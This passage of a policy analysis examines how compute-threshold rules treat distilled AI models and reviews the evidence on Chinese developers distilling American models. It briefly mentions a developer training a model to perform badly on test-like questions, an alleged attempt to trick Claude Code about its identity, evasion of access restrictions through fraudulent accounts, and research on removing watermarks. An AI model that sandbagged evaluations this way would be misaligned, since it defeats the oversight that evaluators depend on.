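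Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that a rule should not count the compute used to pretrain a base model that was openly available before the project began. Records of how developers made such models are often inconsistent, and anyone can get the models for free, so they provide a "zero-effort capability floor". Counting their pretraining would do little to help a regulator judge what the developer added. Casper et al. suggest an exception for anything the same developer published within, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then finish it without having to count the earlier compute.

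The argument for counting the base model's training is that people will use the finished student, and its dangers don't depend on who paid for which part. Both views are reasonable, but with a base model of 50 billion active parameters and 15 trillion pretraining tokens, the ministry's student comes to 10^22 FLOP without the base model and 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP with it, which is 450 times as much.

### Four ways to count

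A rule could ignore the teacher, count the computing it used to write the answers, count its whole training, or test what the student can do instead of counting FLOP. To put numbers on these options, assume that the teacher has 500 billion active parameters and that its developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train it, which is above every threshold mentioned so far.

| What the rule counts | Total without the base model | Total with the base model |
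|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1 × 10^22 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| That, plus the writing of the teacher's answers | 4 × 10^22 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| All that, plus the teacher's training | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Ability only | no FLOP total | no FLOP total |

### Counting the student's own training

The American state laws work this way and count the base model's computing. The amended text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that this definition follows the one in California's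 Senate Bill 53 of 2025, the successor to the vetoed Senate Bill 1047.

On that wording, the computing counted for the ministry's student is less than a twentieth of the threshold. The teacher's computing doesn't count, because the "preceding foundation model" is most naturally the downloaded base model that the ministry altered. New York's act applies only to nongovernmental persons, so a company makes a better example than a ministry. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that a company which only uses other developers' models, including through an API, is not a frontier developer. A distiller also trains a model, but that model is too small to count.

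The definition is less clear about someone who lightly fine-tunes a published model already above 10^26. The result would be a frontier model, but a frontier developer must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing to train it, and the fine-tuner has used hardly any. A court could read the definition either way.

The US government briefly had a rule that measured additions to a base model separately. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models that developers derived from open-weight ones, unless the additional training was large. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the limit as 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of what the most advanced open-weight model had needed, whichever was higher. WilmerHale, another law firm, reported 10^25 and 10%. The ministry's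 run used a thousandth of the lower limit of 10^25 operations.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of most of the rule, shows that it also covered weights above the computing threshold that developers produced abroad in facilities using controlled chips, including weights they had since fine-tuned. The United States claimed jurisdiction over such a model because of the chips, regardless of any teacher model's identity. Approved data centres abroad could keep offering API access. None of this is law now. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that wrote the rule, announced its rescission in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

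Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification makes a significant change (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Commission expects a change to be significant when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the ministry's base model, that threshold is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the distillation run uses less than 1% of it.

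If the company doesn't know how much computing went into the original model, the limit becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22), or a third of 10^25 if the original poses systemic risk. One pass of distillation plus the reinforcement learning above uses 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and a second pass would exceed the lower limit. A company that doesn't know its base model's history can therefore face a limit 45 times lower than one that does, which gives companies a reason to find out. The one-third fraction is only a presumption, and Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission will assess significant change case by case.

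The Commission raised its compute threshold for general-purpose models while drafting the guidelines, which helped the ministry. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final version with the working paper, which had suggested a threshold of about 10^22 FLOP, almost exactly the size of the ministry's distillation run. The final threshold is 10^23 FLOP, and according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) the model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. If the base model's compute is included, the student easily qualifies as general-purpose. But the duties fall on whoever places a model on the EU market, and a ministry that keeps its student to itself does not do that.

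*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how a company that rents out chips could help check whether a customer has crossed a computing threshold. The company adds up all the computing the customer has used, which gives an upper bound on the size of any single job, even if the company doesn't know what the jobs were. This works well for a threshold of 10^26 operations, because few customers have access to enough chips to reach it. The company could rule out almost nobody with a threshold of 10^22, since $13,000 of chip time would be enough to reach it.

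International inspectors would have the same trouble. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 400 times the ministry's run. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre accounts for its chips' activity to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. A centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and the ministry needs about 6,700 of them. To rule out one such run, the accounts would have to be accurate to one part in 13,000.

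A treaty with a high threshold that counts only the student's training will miss the student, but it will seldom cover anything by mistake. Lowering the threshold to 10^22 operations would cover the student, along with every other job that uses 16 chips for two or three weeks.

### Adding the teacher's answers

Producing text takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. With 500 billion active parameters, the teacher uses 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP to produce the ministry's 32 billion tokens, about three times what the student uses to learn from them. If the teacher also writes long reasoning that the customer never receives, the figure could be several times higher. Even ten times as much would be about a thirtieth of 10^25 FLOP.

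Counting the computing used to generate the teacher's answers barely changes the total. Answering questions takes a trained model far less computing than its training did, which is why selling API access makes sense as a business, but the value of the answers comes from that training.

The EU has adopted something close to this rule. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must count all computing "directly contributing to parameter updates", including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A teacher's answers are synthetic data in the ordinary sense. The teacher's own pretraining fits the phrase badly, because it updated the teacher's parameters rather than the student's.

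A customer can count its tokens but usually doesn't know how large the provider's model is. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on the market price of computing, with the reasoning explained in an auditable report. Suppose the ministry pays $10 per million tokens, or $320,000 in all. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent 160,000 chip-hours, which at peak speed would yield 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The price also covers idle chips and profit, so this figure is an upper limit. It is about 18 times the estimate based on the model's size, but both are far below 10^25 FLOP, so the imprecision doesn't matter here.

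They would also set separate thresholds for cost and computing, partly because a bill for API queries is easy to audit even when nobody outside the provider knows how much computing the queries used. That is sound advice for large projects, but a bill of $320,000 wouldn't trigger any cost threshold meant for frontier developers.

The rule must also specify whether answers the developer discarded count. Muennighoff and colleagues bought answers to 59,029 questions and trained on 1,000. If only the final training data counts, less than 2% of the teacher's answers would be included, and a developer could buy a huge number of answers, keep the best and report very little. For this reason, Casper and colleagues think the count should include discarded work.

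Evidence would be easiest to get in the customer version, where the ministry has an account in its own name and paid invoices. In the domestic version, the provider might give the answers away, leaving no price to work from. In the unauthorised version, the ministry has reason to hide its purchases. The additions are so small that few models would be covered by mistake. But every developer that uses machine-written training data would have to keep these accounts, and the ministry's student would still be below the threshold.

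### Adding the teacher's training

Casper and colleagues call it a "distillation loophole" when a student's computing total leaves out the teacher's training, and they think accounting standards that permit this may be of little use. They find the loophole in guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but say the Commission's 2025 draft counts teachers used for distillation. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the computing for DeepSeek-R1, although R1's outputs helped to train V3.

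DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's base model, which complicates the example. Including each model's computing in the other's total would count the same pretraining run twice. Any rule of this kind would have to count each run once and assign it to one model.

The principle is also harder to apply when the teacher belongs to somebody else. It covers what "the developer expends", including its purchases, and the ministry has bought answers. The ministry paid for the teacher's training only in the loose sense that every customer does. On that reading it would count only the computing behind its queries, which again gives 4 × 10^22 FLOP. But Casper and colleagues also treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. In the domestic version, where the provider helps the ministry, the two could well be one developer, and the teacher's 2 × 10^26 FLOP would count. So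 the rule would cover a student trained by a state with its own company's help, but miss one trained by a foreign state that only opened an account.

A treaty could count the full training of any teacher, whoever owned it. The ministry's student would then be above 10^26 FLOP in all three versions, but so would many other models. Google doesn't publish how much computing it used to train Gemini, but if the model that Muennighoff and colleagues queried took more than 10^25 FLOP, then under this rule their 26-minute run on a thousand examples produced a model above the EU's threshold. The same would be true of any small model that someone fine-tuned at home on the data they released.

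Ordinary pretraining raises a worse problem, because its data comes largely from the web, where a good deal of text is now produced with AI models. If 1% of 15 trillion pretraining tokens came from AI models, that would be 150 billion tokens, nearly five times as many as the ministry collected. The developer didn't ask for that text, can't reliably remove it, and often doesn't know which model produced it. A rule triggered by any amount of a teacher's text would cover almost every new language model. Adding a minimum quantity wouldn't fix this, since a minimum low enough to cover the ministry's student would also cover the web-trained model.

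The two cases differ in how the developer got the text. A workable rule would count the teacher only if the developer had queried it, or had someone else query it, to get training data. The evidence would be account records, stored prompts and contracts, most of which the provider or the ministry holds. The rule would also have to address published collections. If a third party posts ten million of a teacher's answers online and the ministry downloads them, Casper and colleagues' exemption for open resources would cover them. Without that exemption, the rule would apply to everyone who used the collection.

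In New York, whether a model was covered could depend on its teacher under the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, if the computing for the student cost more than $5 million.

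This avoided adding any FLOP together. A student model was covered if it had a frontier teacher and met the $5 million floor, which kept out university projects and hobbyists. The floor would also have kept out the ministry's student, because the law counted only the final training run, at average cloud prices, and the ministry's run costs about $13,000. At the same prices, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly enough to pretrain Qwen2.5-32B from scratch, so a developer would have to distil on that scale to reach the floor.

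The definition of knowledge distillation was also narrow. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Reinforcement learning on a teacher's grades is arguably not supervised learning, and the definition would also exclude a student that is as large as its teacher or clearly weaker. The clause applied only to students of a model that had itself passed 10^26 operations, so it did not cover a student's student.

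Most of the act's duties fell on "large developers", companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A company that distilled one model for $5 million would have made a frontier model without taking on those duties. It would have had to distill about twenty models at that price to reach the threshold. In practice, the distillation clause would have applied mainly to big companies distilling their own models.

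New York later repealed the distillation clause. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026. The 2025 bill was to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after becoming law, so the clause may have been in force briefly. The amendment replaced the 2025 article with the 10^26 definition that follows California's. Cooley confirms that it removed both the cost threshold and the distillation clause. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of October 2026, neither New York's law nor California's has any provision on distillation.

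### Testing abilities instead

FLOP is a proxy for ability, so a rule could test the student directly, regardless of how its developer made it. EU law already leaves room for this, because a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP can still count as having high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission has kept wide discretion to define "the most advanced models" because the standard will change.

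That wording suits the Commission's purpose but would probably not cover the ministry, because a student is usually weaker than its teacher, and the teacher may not be the strongest model on the market. A treaty could instead set a fixed level of dangerous ability, such as giving useful help with a nerve agent, and cover any student that reaches it, whatever its size. This would also cover the kind of system described in *D-Skill*, a downloaded model with a set of instructions, but testers would have to examine the model together with its instructions and tools, because the weights alone would fall below that level.

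A test of a model's abilities would also cover models trained without a teacher. That is appropriate if the treaty is meant to control dangerous models. But if the agency is trying to show that the student derives from a declared model, similar ability is poor evidence, because two developers can reach similar scores independently.

Distilled models improve unevenly, so the choice of test strongly affects how capable they appear. The student that learned from GPT-5.2-chat would have shown a large improvement on a mathematics exam and almost none on a science exam. An agency concerned with weapons would need tests of the relevant knowledge and laboratory skill, which are harder to write and mark.

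Evaluators also need access to the model. Scher and Thiergart write that an evaluator must ensure that it has the right model, that neither side can steal from the other during the test, and that the test measures what it should. They describe the science of evaluation as being at an early stage. A ministry could present a weaker model, or train the real one to do badly on questions that look like a test. Baker and colleagues point out that even a verified result, such as a score below an agreed level on a risk test, does not show whether the rule addresses the real danger.

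A pure ability rule is also circular, because the agency can test the student only if the treaty covers it, and it learns whether the treaty covers it by testing. Inspectors can use a published model, or one sold through an API, like anyone else, but the ministry's student is on the ministry's own chips, where they can't use it without permission. A treaty could avoid this problem with a low FLOP threshold that gives the agency only a right to test, with stricter duties depending on the result. To cover the ministry's run, that threshold would have to be 10^22 or lower. At that level the agency would have the right to test a very large number of harmless models, and it would still have to find out that the ministry had trained a model.

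## The DeepSeek allegations and the evidence published since

Before an agency could test the ministry's student model, it would have to find out that the model existed. American AI companies have faced much the same problem since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the US government now accuses six Chinese developers of training on American models' answers without permission. To prove this in full, an accuser would have to show that a developer collected a teacher model's answers, trained its own model on them, and got a much better model as a result. The public evidence of collection is fairly good, but the evidence of training is mostly inference, and nobody has measured how much the training helped.

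### OpenAI's accusation and DeepSeek's denial

DeepSeek released its general-purpose model V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. DeepSeek gave away the weights, and its app soon topped the iPhone chart of free downloads. OpenAI then said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models. OpenAI investigated DeepSeek, among other companies, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

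OpenAI did not publish the records of those accounts, so outsiders could not check who owned them or what the owners asked. The bans are weak evidence even that the owners were collecting the model's answers. If some of the accounts did belong to DeepSeek, the answers could have gone into V3, R1, or an abandoned experiment.

DeepSeek describes training R1 without an outside teacher model. The company applied reinforcement learning to V3's base model, using problems with checkable answers, to produce R1-Zero, which had no worked reasoning to copy. It then used R1-Zero's output to prepare the first reasoning examples for R1. Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, along with the referees' comments and DeepSeek's replies. In those replies, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded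 that V3's base model could have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, because its pretraining text came from the web, which already contained a good deal of text written by those models. If a rule were triggered by any amount of a teacher's text, that concession alone would be enough to classify V3 as a student of OpenAI's models.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Nature that he could not be certain R1 was trained without OpenAI examples. But other laboratories had tried the recipe, and their results suggested to him that it worked well enough without them. His view is reasonable, and a referee probably could not establish much more. Referees judge a method from its description and results, and a developer could publish a recipe that works while also using something it did not disclose.

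Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, is more confident. He told the US House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that DeepSeek made R1 with a distillation attack, and he pointed to a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model. But external data could be exam questions or public collections of code, so the phrase doesn't identify a teacher model.

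### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

OpenAI returned to the subject on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the same committee. According to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, the company alleged that DeepSeek had continued to take ChatGPT's answers over the previous year, while reportedly preparing a major new model. *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), from The Deep View, reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its models by "obfuscated methods". OpenAI also wrote that Chinese model providers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors through distillation. According to Just Security, the company told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions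 and were systematically harvesting answers.

This accusation is more specific than the one from 2025, because OpenAI tied the conduct to DeepSeek's employees. But it mostly concerns the year after R1 came out, so it can't establish what R1 was trained on. The remark about university laboratories is easy to believe, because a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had published a paper about distilling o1-mini.

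Eleven days later, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had conducted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. The table applies the resulting rate, roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, to each company's total.

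| Company | Exchanges | Share | Tokens at Lambert's rate | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.9% | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | reasoning, grading of answers, rewriting of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 20.5% | 32 to 85 billion | agents, coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 78.5% | 120 to 325 billion | coding agents, use of tools |

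DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the public argument, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. CNAS writes that the tokens, "even divided among the three", would exceed R1's whole fine-tuning dataset by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that dataset at 6.4 billion tokens. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion, or 8 to 21 times as many, but the actual split was far from equal, and on the same estimates DeepSeek's share is smaller than the R1 dataset. Anthropic doesn't date DeepSeek's requests, so they may have come after R1.

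At Lambert's rate, the ministry's training run would take between 4.5 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP instead of about 10^22, still at most about a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and request metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, and the metadata on its requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans, and noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during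 the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

This is the best public evidence of collection, but it depends on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports the chip export controls that it says distillation undermines. An error in the count seems more likely than a fabrication. The reseller networks mixed the developers' requests with unrelated customers' requests, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated them.

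The claim that the developers trained on the answers is inferred from what they asked for. DeepSeek's accounts had Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against rubrics, and produce "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. It is hard to think of a reason to request all of this other than to train a Chinese language model. Google has described a similar campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting reasoning, but did not name those responsible.

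### Kimi K3 and the government's case

The US government took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memo to agency heads from Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the memo accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. Kratsios was more careful about the results, warning that foreign developers could release products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, a security industry association.

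In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which DW described as a rival on key benchmarks to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. The Trump administration alleged that Moonshot had built it by distillation. Moonshot denied this and credited its own innovations, according to a Reuters report in Military Times, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark here is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text that can sometimes carry over into a student model.

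The government makes its fullest case in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

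The agencies write that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3 and data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. They also allege that StepFun drew on nine models from Anthropic and OpenAI for its Step 4, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning.

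The entry on DeepSeek contains a plain mistake. The agencies write that the company gathered data "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, and they date R1's release to early 2025. They then list twelve American models as the source. These are the listed models by the date on which their developers released them:

| Released | Models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|
| Before R1 (January 2025) | GPT-4, GPT-4o, and "GPT-4 Mini" if that means GPT-4o mini |
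| February to June 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, and "GPT-4 Nano" if that means GPT-4.1 nano |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

At most three of the twelve listed models existed when DeepSeek released R1, and DeepSeek could have learned much about long reasoning from even fewer of them. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, including a revised R1 in May and V3.2 towards the end of the year, and the agencies may have had those versions in mind. That would explain most of the list but not the dates, because nobody could have collected answers by the middle of the year from GPT-5, released in August, or Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September.

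The other lists mix different kinds of conduct. Moonshot's includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so using it required no fraudulent account. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and check software for internal use, which may have breached Anthropic's terms but isn't distillation.

They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure covers only the rented computing for V3's final training run, so it leaves out a great deal, including earlier research. But purchased answers are unlikely to be a large part of what is missing. At $10 per million tokens, the price assumed earlier for the ministry, a billion tokens cost $10,000. DeepSeek would have had to buy 560 billion tokens to double its published cost, which is more than Lambert's highest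 estimate for all three companies that Anthropic named.

The charge about K3 is plausible, but the dates limit how much it can explain. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model and its safety tests, dates from June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Moonshot would therefore have had only a few weeks to use Fable 5's answers, which is enough for fine-tuning but hardly for pretraining a large model. It could also have used earlier Claude models, several of which are on the agencies' list. The agencies give no figure for what they call "significant". Moonshot's denial and the agencies' charge can't both be right, and neither side has published anything that would let an outsider decide between them.

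The agencies do not say how they know what went into DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. They may know more than they can publish, since the NSA collects foreign communications. But when a government asks readers to rely on evidence they can't see, mistakes in the published evidence make its claims less credible. An international agency would have the same difficulty if one party accused another based on secret intelligence.

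### What Beijing knew and what it replied

The agencies write that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". US intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" to mean a probability of 55% to 80%. Awareness is a weaker charge than direction, because a government can know what its companies are doing and welcome the results without having asked for it.

Chinese officials knew of the allegations by the summer of 2026. Anthropic had published its figures in February, and US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. It is less clear what the government knew in 2024 and 2025, when much of the alleged collecting took place. CNAS describes one way it could have found out. A congressional committee found that large resellers route traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, both state-linked,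 and Chinese law obliges carriers to cooperate with the security services. The state could therefore have seen the traffic, but this isn't evidence that anyone looked.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a report carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. The government documents encourage distillation in general, but none tells companies to distil American models. In January 2026, eight agencies issued a policy package for AI in manufacturing that includes support for training, fine-tuning and distillation, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have promoted ways to reduce computing requirements. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. This suggests that the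 regulator had not ordered such collection, though another part of the government might have.

Three people told Reuters that American officials at the Chengdu meeting warned that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. One US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to such theft, but made no concrete commitments. The US Commerce Department and China's Cyberspace Administration did not comment.

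China has publicly rejected the accusations as "hegemonism" and argued that American companies do similar things. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai treats the accusations as a new round of American technology controls, driven by unease about Chinese progress, especially China's open models.

The complaint about American companies has some merit. OpenAI has pointed out that Elon Musk, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against it, admitted using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary, or of entities under its jurisdiction or direction, so xAI's conduct would fall outside the definition whatever OpenAI had permitted. The definition may suit American legislation and sanctions, but a treaty could hardly use it, because China would have to agree to a definition under which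 only its own side can offend. The usual defence is that distillation is a standard technique. Nobody in the dispute denies this, but it does not answer the complaint that developers used fraudulent accounts to distil models whose owners had refused them access.

If the official's account is right, China accepts in principle that some of this conduct could be theft, which gives the two governments a little common ground. Chinese developers now have models of their own to protect. In January, according to Reuters, researchers at the Chinese army's Army Engineering University published a paper on how others might copy a model without access to its weights and how to mask the information that its public answers reveal.

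### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The NSA, FBI and CISA take much the same view. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports their claim that distillation has narrowed the performance gap and cut the costs of research and computing. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disputed the official's assessment, describing distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, is a critic of the Chinese developers, but his *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) also calls the role of distillation in China's AI sector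 "not decisive".

The practice is common, and much of it is done openly. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, having GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Alibaba researchers published a paper in April 2025 about using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that one expensive query to an American model gives a Chinese team an example it can keep and reuse.

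CNAS makes the most developed argument that the distillation campaigns are worthwhile. It says the companies are technically skilled and operate in a highly competitive market, so it "would be a remarkable strategic error" for them to run such campaigns for no gain. That is reasonable, but it shows only that the companies expected the gains to justify the expense and risk. At $10 per million tokens, Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million to $4 million, shared among three companies. They may have paid less, as the agencies describe teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk. A fairly small improvement would justify that cost, even with the risk of sanctions.

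CNAS adds that China's industry for producing expert training data is weaker than that of the United States, which may leave Chinese developers more dependent on American models' answers. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan, who said that Chinese companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, who seemed to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. Both are in a position to know, but neither estimated the size of the effect.

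Measuring the effect of distillation would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS acknowledges that analysts have neither the starting model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models are closer to American ones on science, mathematics and coding than on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Distillation could produce that pattern, since skills with checkable answers are easier to copy, but so could a company's decision to use its limited computing on the skills customers pay for.

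Distillation could matter more for fine-tuning than for pretraining, judging roughly by the quantities involved. At Lambert's rate, Moonshot took at most 85 billion tokens from Claude, about 0.5% of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which it pretrained Kimi K2. Other providers' models would add to the total, but probably not enough to replace pretraining. Most of a Chinese model's general knowledge therefore comes from the text, chips and engineering that its developer supplied. But 85 billion tokens is a lot of fine-tuning data, more than ten times what DeepSeek used for R1 by Epoch's estimate.

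Moonshot and MiniMax accounted for nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic reported, and they mainly wanted to improve their models' agentic and coding abilities. Public experiments offer the least evidence that skill at such long tasks transfers from teacher to student. The two companies evidently believed that it did, and they could check by testing the student before paying for more exchanges. MiniMax quickly switched to Anthropic's newest model, which suggests that it was satisfied with the results.

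Distillation probably gave Chinese developers a real advantage in particular skills, especially coding and tool use, and helped them reach the market sooner. "Main reason" and "core" are much stronger claims, and the agencies have published nothing that supports them. Those claims are least plausible for DeepSeek's January 2025 breakthrough, because its published training method seems to work without an outside teacher model. They are more plausible for the 2026 models. Both sides also have reasons to bias their estimates. Anthropic argues that people who overlook distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that chip controls have failed. Cheung points out that admitting to copying would undermine Beijing's claim of technological self-reliance.

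### Military researchers and their student models

The six companies are commercial developers, so they are poor stand-ins for a defence ministry. Reuters examined military research separately in July 2026, reviewing more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which Jamestown had compiled.

The closest match to the ministry is Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Its researchers wanted a model that could summarise software code, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code and trained a Chinese model on them, to run entirely inside military networks. By their own account, the student's summaries were about as accurate, complete and concise as the teacher's. (Reuters describes the unit as working on military intelligence and cyber-warfare. Cheung thinks it may belong to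 the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.)

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a text classifier. One proposed use was social media monitoring. A team at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand.

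These student models were small and did one job each, and their teachers were old or modest models such as GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. None of the students would come close to the level of danger that a treaty on powerful AI is meant to address. Several other examples in the two reviews don't involve an American teacher. Researchers at the army's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone. Engineers at China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company, distilled large surveillance models to run inside street cameras. Cheung writes that most of the research on public security appears to use Chinese models as teachers, so it resembles the domestic version of the ministry's case on a smaller scale.

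The evidence that Chinese military researchers hide what they distil is mixed. Cheung cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China about making a distillation-based attack stealthier. But its title shows that it is about planting hidden behaviour in federated learning, in which many participants train one model together, and not about concealing which teacher a student model learned from. Cheung also describes work by researchers at the PLA Information Engineering University on removing a model's watermark while keeping what it learned from its teacher. This is more relevant, but it is still only published research on a method.

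A military that wants a strong model can more easily use a commercial one. CNAS reports that PLA Unit 61716, which handles psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a military user can run a model on its own machines and benefit from anything the model learned from Claude or GPT, without that use appearing in the American providers' logs.

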